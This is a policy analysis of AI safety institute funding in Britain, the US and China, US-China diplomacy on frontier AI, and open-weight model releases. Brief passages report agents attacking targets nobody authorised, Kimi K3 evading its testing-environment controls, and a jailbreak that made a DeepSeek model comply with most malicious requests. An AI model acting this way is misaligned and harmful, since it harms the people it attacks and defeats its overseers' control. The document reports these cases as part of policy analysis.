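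The spending plan of October 2025 nevertheless implied a slow decline, because £60 million buys less each year. With inflation at 2%, the Bank of England's target, the value of the 2029/30 budget in 2025/26 prices would be:

£60 million ÷ 1.02⁴ = £60 million ÷ 1.082 = £55.4 million

That is 16% less than the £66 million of 2025/26. A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, without saying when it would arrive. The timing makes a large difference, as the same calculation shows for both countries:

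| Case | Starting budget | Later budget | Later budget in starting-year prices | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, October 2025 plan | £66 million (2025/26) | £60 million (2029/30) | £55.4 million | −16% |
| UK, extra £120 million spread evenly over three years from April 2027 | £66 million (2025/26) | £100 million (2029/30) | £92.4 million | +40% |
| UK, extra £120 million all spent before April 2029 | £66 million (2025/26) | £60 million (2029/30) | £55.4 million | −16% |
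| US, CAISI request granted | $11 million (2026) | $27 million (2027) | $26.5 million | +141% |
| US, CAISI budget frozen | $11 million (2026) | $11 million (2027) | $10.8 million | −2% |

Ministers could therefore truthfully announce a large increase and still leave the institute smaller at the end of the decade than it was in 2025. But the promise followed a year of incidents and reversed a planned budget squeeze, which fits the view that the Western retreat was temporary.

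The institute's budget also leaves out some British safety spending. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million would go to a new laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support that laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits could be worth more than the whole increase in the institute's budget. The government also tests both companies' products, and the donations might make ministers slightly slower to publish damaging results.

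The strongest evidence that Britain's commitment will last is that the institute, founded by Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, survived Labour's victory in 2024 and Burnham's arrival in 2026. Burnham credited Sunak with creating "a global asset" and relied on the institute's letter about loss of control to set out his own policy. But because the institute is a directorate, a minister could still close or redirect it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

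### What CnAISDA is, and why Beijing supports it

The fullest account of China's counterpart is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. The study found that the counterpart was a coalition of existing institutions with no separate staff, research teams or budget. The coalition's website was only in English, and its telephone number and address belonged to Tsinghua University in Beijing.

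The members are leading universities, state-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and research bodies under the industry ministry. One of the ministry's bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little history in AI safety but coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent development interests alongside the safety specialists.

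During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's official safety institute, and some put up websites claiming the role. Combining them in a network let the government avoid choosing one. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so a network structure does not by itself show that a government lacks interest.

The Chinese state mainly provides endorsement. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who became CnAISDA's public champion, wrote that the institute had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish exactly what this involved. They think the backing came mostly from a wish to take part in international discussions. The launch in Paris and the English website fit that explanation. So does the name, which puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

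The English and Chinese versions of the document presented at the launch also differ. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference is small, but it matters because a threshold is a commitment that others could check.

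The best argument against this diplomatic explanation is that the people involved seem sincerely worried. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if humanity did nothing, it would be "eliminated" by more powerful AI. That July, the Party's leadership also set a goal of establishing a system to supervise AI safety, and an April 2025 Politburo session called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. But Yao's fears better explain why scientists wanted an institute than why officials approved one. The Party's goals would be stronger evidence if the government had given CnAISDA money or a duty to pursue them.

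Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA tests models itself, but several of its member institutions do. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the industry ministry's main research academy have run evaluations on subjects ranging from outputs that harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is sometimes unclear. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also directs a separate institute for the city of Beijing, which appears to test Chinese models for safety.

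China does more AI safety testing than CnAISDA's lack of a budget suggests. It has the specialists, and a body the size of Britain's institute would cost the state very little. But it has no central institution that is required to test frontier models, has a right of access to them and publishes its results. Since neither skill nor money seems to be the obstacle, the absence of such an institution probably reflects Chinese leaders' priorities, at least as of mid-2025.

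### The international network

Ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes by the Paris summit in February 2025, although the newer ones had wider aims. When France and India announced theirs in January, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. An international network, which the United States first chaired, lets the institutes compare methods and test models together.

The United States promised the network $11 million, but $3.8 million of this was to come through the US foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute became the network's coordinator when the network changed its name in December 2025. CAISI still convened the members in New Delhi two months later, but the United States no longer led the network as it had when it was the first chair.

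China was not a founding member, and joint work would be difficult because BAAI is on an American trade blacklist and many in Washington worry that technical cooperation would help China build more dangerous models. Singapore has nevertheless worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A published joint test between a Western institute and a CnAISDA member would show more about Chinese priorities than CnAISDA's presence at another summit, because the Chinese side would have to let foreigners see how its models fail.

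### Budget changes that would separate the views

The three views of the reversal predict different budgets and powers for the institutes, and the changes below would help to tell them apart.

| Change | When to look | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Congress gives CAISI about $27 million for 2027 | When the final 2027 figures are out | Against a lasting reversal, though one year's money is easy to withdraw |
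| The president's 2028 budget keeps or raises that sum | Due by law on 1 February 2027, though the 2027 request came at least two months late | The same, and stronger if the rest of NIST is still shrinking |
| Congress gives CAISI a statutory duty to test models, and money that lasts several years | Any time from January 2027 | Strong evidence against a lasting reversal |
| CAISI publishes fewer than four reports in fiscal 2027 | 30 September 2027 | A retreat in practice, even with a larger budget |
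| Britain publishes the yearly split of the extra £120 million | The new financial year on 1 April, or the spending review planned for 2027 | A temporary retreat if the money continues to 2029/30; little if it runs out earlier |
| A Chinese ministry funds a central body to test frontier models | Late March, when central departments usually publish their budgets | Strong evidence against the view that the reversal never happened |
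| China cuts its support for safety testing | The same budgets, or the closure of a member's testing programme | Against a lasting reversal, especially if leaders feel behind on technology |

The American and Chinese budgets need to be compared. If Congress refuses CAISI's funding increase in the same year that Beijing funds a testing body, that would be the clearest budget evidence yet for a lasting reversal. If both bodies grow, the West narrows the gap through its own expansion, and more people check frontier models than before.

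Singer and colleagues note that the Chinese government has so far kept its options open by not naming a single institution as its safety institute, so choosing one would be a real decision. But funding alone would not show what a new centre tests, because it could spend the money on the political questions that already dominate compulsory testing. Its first published evaluation would show whether it had also tested if models help with weapons or hacking, or show signs of resisting control.

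## What China says and does as its models near the frontier

When Chinese models were far behind American ones, officials in Beijing could call for caution without asking Chinese companies to give up much. In 2026 several Chinese models came within a few months of the best American ones, and foreign businesses began using them for paid work. Caution now requires companies to give up more, so the choices Chinese leaders and developers make about their strongest models are better evidence of whether the reversal will last than the speeches of 2024 and 2025.

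### Three predictions

In Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie model, Chinese policy follows leaders' confidence in the country's technology, so control should tighten as China closes the gap. Another account predicts the opposite. A country that trails favours restraint because limits on frontier AI mainly hold back the leader, and it drops the idea once it catches up. The most pessimistic account predicts that Chinese officials will treat any proposal to slow down as an attempt to contain China, whatever the size of the gap. They might still regulate AI at home, but they would refuse to do so jointly with other countries.

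The catch-up account is too vague to test as it stands, because some kinds of restraint help a follower and others hurt it. Suppose the leader scores 370 on an index of ability, the follower scores 340, and each gains 10 points a month. The follower is then three months behind. Four invented arrangements would have very different results after a year:

| Arrangement | Leader's score | Follower's score | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's score |
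|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 490 | 460 | 3 |
| Nobody goes above 370 | 370 | 370 | 0 |
| Both slow to 5 points a month | 430 | 400 | 6 |
| Both slow down, and chip controls hold the follower to 3 points a month | 430 | 376 | 18 |

A country that was behind in AI and cared only about its position would welcome the ceiling, hesitate over the equal slowdown and refuse the slowdown with chip controls. Salib (2026) similarly argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries.

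### How close the models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by then Fable 5.2 led with 368.

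Part of that gap depends on when it is measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Comparing lags at launch avoids this problem. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its launch in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it launched on 1 December.

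Other measures give larger gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models on general ability and on the length of tasks they can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the gap in hacking. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates the gap in computing capacity. The Decoder reports another estimate of computing capacity, which Anthropic cited in a policy paper.

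| Measure | Size of the gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best Chinese open-weight model | 93 days in December, 64 at launch | Raschka |
| Epoch AI's general index, open and closed models | About four months on average | Mozilla |
| Length of task, open and closed models | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, open and closed models | Six to seven months | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia and the world's largest, in Tennessee | About 7% of the capacity | Epoch AI |
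| All of Huawei's computing capacity and Nvidia's, 2026 | About 4% of the capacity | The Decoder |

These figures differ partly because they come from different tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once most models can pass a test, their scores bunch near the top and the gap looks small. The state-run Global Times cites a Stanford report that puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, but a small gap in scores can represent several months of work.

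A gap in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that their tasks are longer by a factor of:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

When a closed model can do a task that takes a person 12 hours, an open one can do a task that takes about seven. If the doubling time for task length fell to 3.5 months and the lag stayed the same, the closed model's task would be 2.4 times as long as the open one's. Chinese developers could then stay the same number of months behind while the gap in what their models can do widened.

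The gap in hacking is probably larger because Mythos was an unusually big advance in that one skill, whereas a general index averages over many skills. The gap in computing is larger still because it measures what developers put in, not the results they get. Chinese companies can get good results from fewer chips by using efficient methods, renting American chips in data centres abroad, or distilling American models. Anthropic also cites chip smuggling. But computing capacity also determines how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. In the estimate The Decoder reports, Huawei falls to 2% of Nvidia's capacity in 2027, so the gap between models could grow again.

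All the model comparisons leave out private models. As Raschka points out, a laboratory may have reached a given score earlier with one of these. The leading American companies have stronger models than they sell, so the true gap may be longer than three months.

Chinese leaders can find reasons in these numbers for either confidence or alarm. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" in June and wanted China to have its own. A few weeks later, Kimi K3 was the pride of the Shanghai conference. The lag at launch is a good measure for testing the Carnegie model because anyone can calculate it and Chinese leaders probably notice launches. By that measure, their confidence should have risen during 2026.

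### What Xi and the security minister said

In his Shanghai speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. He also told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, roughly the dangers of the technology itself and those that follow from its use. Premier Li had made the point about human control at the same conference a year earlier, but this time it came from China's top leader. The speech affected how officials talk. Two months later, when a journalist asked about AI's dangers, a foreign ministry spokesman listed almost the same pair of risks.

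The state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six major risks in his September article, according to Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. The first was to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Chen feared that hostile people would use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and on a large scale. He described Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China.

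Chen gave the Party's control of opinion priority over dangerous capabilities, which supports the view that the reversal never happened. But Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, notes that Chen's ministry also warns that people could use AI to create weapons. Cowhig discusses these warnings alongside the government's "AI Plus" plan, which promotes AI throughout the economy, research and public services. Neither Chen nor Xi suggested slowing the plan down.

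### Which part of Amodei's essay Beijing rejected

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, unintentionally tested these positions on 12 September, when he published an essay calling for slower progress and tighter limits on China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

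Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders enough time to confirm it. He did not propose to stop training models.

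Amodei separately asked Washington to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to Chinese buyers, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He thought such measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). But he also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation.

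Chinese replies came over four days:

| Date | Who | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Global Times editorial | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" for containing China |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" will disrupt global governance |
| 15 September | Guo Jiakun, asked about the calls to slow down | Countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" |
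| 16 September | Experts in Global Times | Both sides of the American debate want to contain China |

The clearest Chinese objections were to the chip controls. Global Times accused Amodei of seeking to hold back China's AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to exclude it. China's commerce ministry also accused the United States of seeking dominance in AI. Stan presents the ministry's accusation as a response to the essay, but *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) links it to an earlier dispute, in which American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation.

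The foreign ministry's view of slowing down is less clear. "Fearmongering" sounds more like a description of the warnings about catastrophe than of chip controls. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) also presents Guo's remark as a response to the executives Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had called for a slower pace. But when a journalist asked Guo the next day about those calls and about AI's risks, he did not dismiss either, and he neither accepted a slowdown nor ruled one out. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he cited TC260's new safety framework and said that no country or company could solve the problem alone.

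Analysts drew different conclusions from this. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia told the Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on terms set by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, who researches Chinese AI safety, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, because the new framework covers autonomous agents and AI that improves itself. Both seem to be right, since China can share Amodei's concerns about the risks and still reject a pause on American companies' terms.

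The best evidence for the containment account is Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, also in Global Times. American technology executives wanted to slow down, while House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Qi's experts read both positions as containment. If they see the same motive behind a proposal and its opposite, the content of the proposal can hardly matter to them. But these experts on trade and telecommunications do not make policy, and Global Times is more combative than the foreign ministry. Even its editorial warned that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control, which would be an odd argument if the editors thought the risk was invented.

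The response to the essay is therefore weak evidence about which prediction is right. Amodei proposed roughly the fourth arrangement in the table above, a slowdown with chip controls. Any follower would refuse that, whatever it thought about safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing. A proposal to slow down without chip controls would be a much better test. Britain's Manchester Compact comes closest, since it proposes independent checks on developers but no limits on China's chips. If Chinese officials call that containment too, the pessimistic account will look much stronger.

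The American government did not accept the proposal to slow down either. That weekend Trump said that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins". But the Chinese spokesman talked about preventing loss of control, while Trump played down the danger. The reversal had therefore lasted, at least in what the two governments said, nineteen months after the Paris summit.

### What the two presidents agreed

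American and Chinese officials planned to discuss frontier AI risks in mid-September, before a meeting between Trump and Xi scheduled for 24 September. After the summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

The presidents met again in November, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke compares the two versions in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The most specific claim was still Scott Bessent's, that there was an unwritten agreement on human involvement in military decisions.

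Bessent's claim is plausible, since in September Sun Lei, one of China's diplomats at the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. But neither government has written the principle down, so either could easily forget or reinterpret it. The words China used in November repeat Xi's July speech almost exactly, so Chinese officials made no new concessions in Shenzhen.

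The incident channel could become the most useful result of the talks, because incidents can cross borders quickly. If agents from a Chinese laboratory broke into American systems, or the reverse, officials in the country the agents came from would need to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. To use the channel, a government would have to admit to a rival that a company had lost control of its system, which is much harder than saying that humans should stay in control. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that either government is prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

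Observers should look for a named office on each side, a shared definition of an incident and a date for the next meeting. If the two governments publish these while American chip controls stay in place, the containment account will be harder to defend. If talks stop every time Washington tightens the controls, Chinese leaders are probably treating safety cooperation as something to trade. That pattern would fit all three predictions to some extent, but it would count against the idea that Chinese leaders think China itself needs the cooperation.

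### What Chinese developers publish

None of the three Chinese companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had published one by late 2025. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the most detailed Chinese framework with Concordia AI and released it in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for intolerable dangers and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for several dangers, including deception, self-replication, and help with hacking and weapons. It reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

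This shows that Chinese specialists can run dangerous-capability tests and are willing to publish awkward results, but not that the companies with the strongest models use such tests to decide what to release. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model became available to download. The company rated R1's own safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It found that adding a system to screen risky exchanges made R1 much safer, but anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave that system out.

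Outside evaluators have found weaknesses too. In 2025, CAISI used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's most secure model, which then complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI has an interest in promoting American models, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 had evaded the controls on its testing environment.

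American models have done similar things, so the British finding doesn't show that Chinese developers are unusually careless. It is more informative that Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than three months later. Moonshot may have improved its safeguards in between, but neither it nor a Chinese regulator is publicly known to have delayed the release because of the finding.

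Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model without asking permission, but the results come too late to affect the release. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent researchers auditing open models. According to The Straits Times, China has made no proposal like Amodei's for evaluators who work inside the companies. A Chinese developer would be doing something new if it invited outside testers in before publishing a model's weights and then released their report.

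### Why open weights are the sharpest test

Limits on open-weight models would do China more economic harm than most other safety measures. A government worried about dangerous capabilities has good reason to act before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But Chinese companies have won customers abroad by releasing their models for free. Cloutier and colleagues judge that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Qi quotes JPMorgan analysts as writing that China is "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution".

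Chinese companies now dominate the market for open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the most important open-weight releases since 2023. Chinese developers made two of the eight released in 2023 and 2024, and nine of the ten released between January 2025 and August 2026.

Withholding the best Chinese models from other BRICS countries would also do China serious diplomatic harm, because it would look like the American behaviour that Chinese officials criticise. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, Xi proposed an initiative for open-source AI and promised that China would help set up a BRICS open-source community, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026). China will chair the group in 2027 and host its next summit.

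If a regulator had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 60 days of safety tests, the model would have been 124 days behind at its launch instead of 64, almost as far behind as DeepSeek's R1 was in early 2025. The delay could have cancelled nearly two years of progress by this measure. Accepting such a setback would be strong evidence that a government is concerned about frontier AI.

Chinese developers argue that openness is a safety measure, because defenders can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate, because the American models it tried had tighter restrictions and were less useful for forensic work. Open weights also let foreign institutes find flaws that a company might prefer to hide.

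The safety argument for open models works best when they are well behind closed ones. If open models trail by six months in hacking ability, defenders with access to closed models have six months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download the same ability. This head start shrinks as the lag does. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a government can't fix people's vulnerability to a new disease the way a company fixes software. Openness may therefore be good for safety today but dangerous a few generations of models later, so a sensible policy would depend on what each model can do.

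By early December 2026 no Chinese authority was publicly known to have adopted such a policy, and the United States had not adopted one either. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open-weight models during the summer and decided against it, and the US testing framework exempts American open models. China would therefore go further than the US federal government if it required even a basic test for dangerous capabilities before a company published a model's weights.

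But a Chinese company may stop publishing weights for reasons other than safety. A company can earn more from a model when customers must pay it for access, and in 2025 Alibaba offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. Chinese leaders might also keep a strong hacking model secret to use it themselves, as Zhou's wish for a Chinese Mythos suggests. A limit on release is evidence about safety only if the company or regulator links it to test results, or if it applies to models that would have been profitable to release.

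### Observations that would favour each prediction

| Observation | When to look | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator holds back open weights because of a dangerous-capability test | At each major release, especially if the lag at launch is two months or less | Confidence brings control |
| Regulators ease the rules after two launches in a row with a longer lag | Within a year of the second launch | Confidence brings control, because the same theory predicts looser rules when leaders feel behind |
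| Officials stop talking about loss of control after a Chinese model takes the lead | The next Shanghai conference or safety framework after that | Catching up ends restraint |
| China supports a ceiling on ability but refuses an equal slowdown | During talks with the United States or at the G20 | Catching up ends restraint, since a follower gains from a ceiling |
| China calls the Manchester Compact containment, though it includes no chip controls | Before the G20 summit in November 2027 | Any slowdown looks like containment |
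| China accepts independent checks while American chip controls continue | The same talks | Strong evidence against the containment account |
| BRICS governments agree on safety tests for the open models they share | The 2027 summit in China | Against both the catch-up and containment accounts |

Until a Chinese model leads, supporters of the catch-up account can explain away contrary evidence by saying that China has not caught up yet. They should therefore decide in advance what counts as catching up. A reasonable standard would be a Chinese model outscoring every public American model on a general index for three months. If Chinese regulators kept or tightened their rules during those months, that would be strong evidence against the account.
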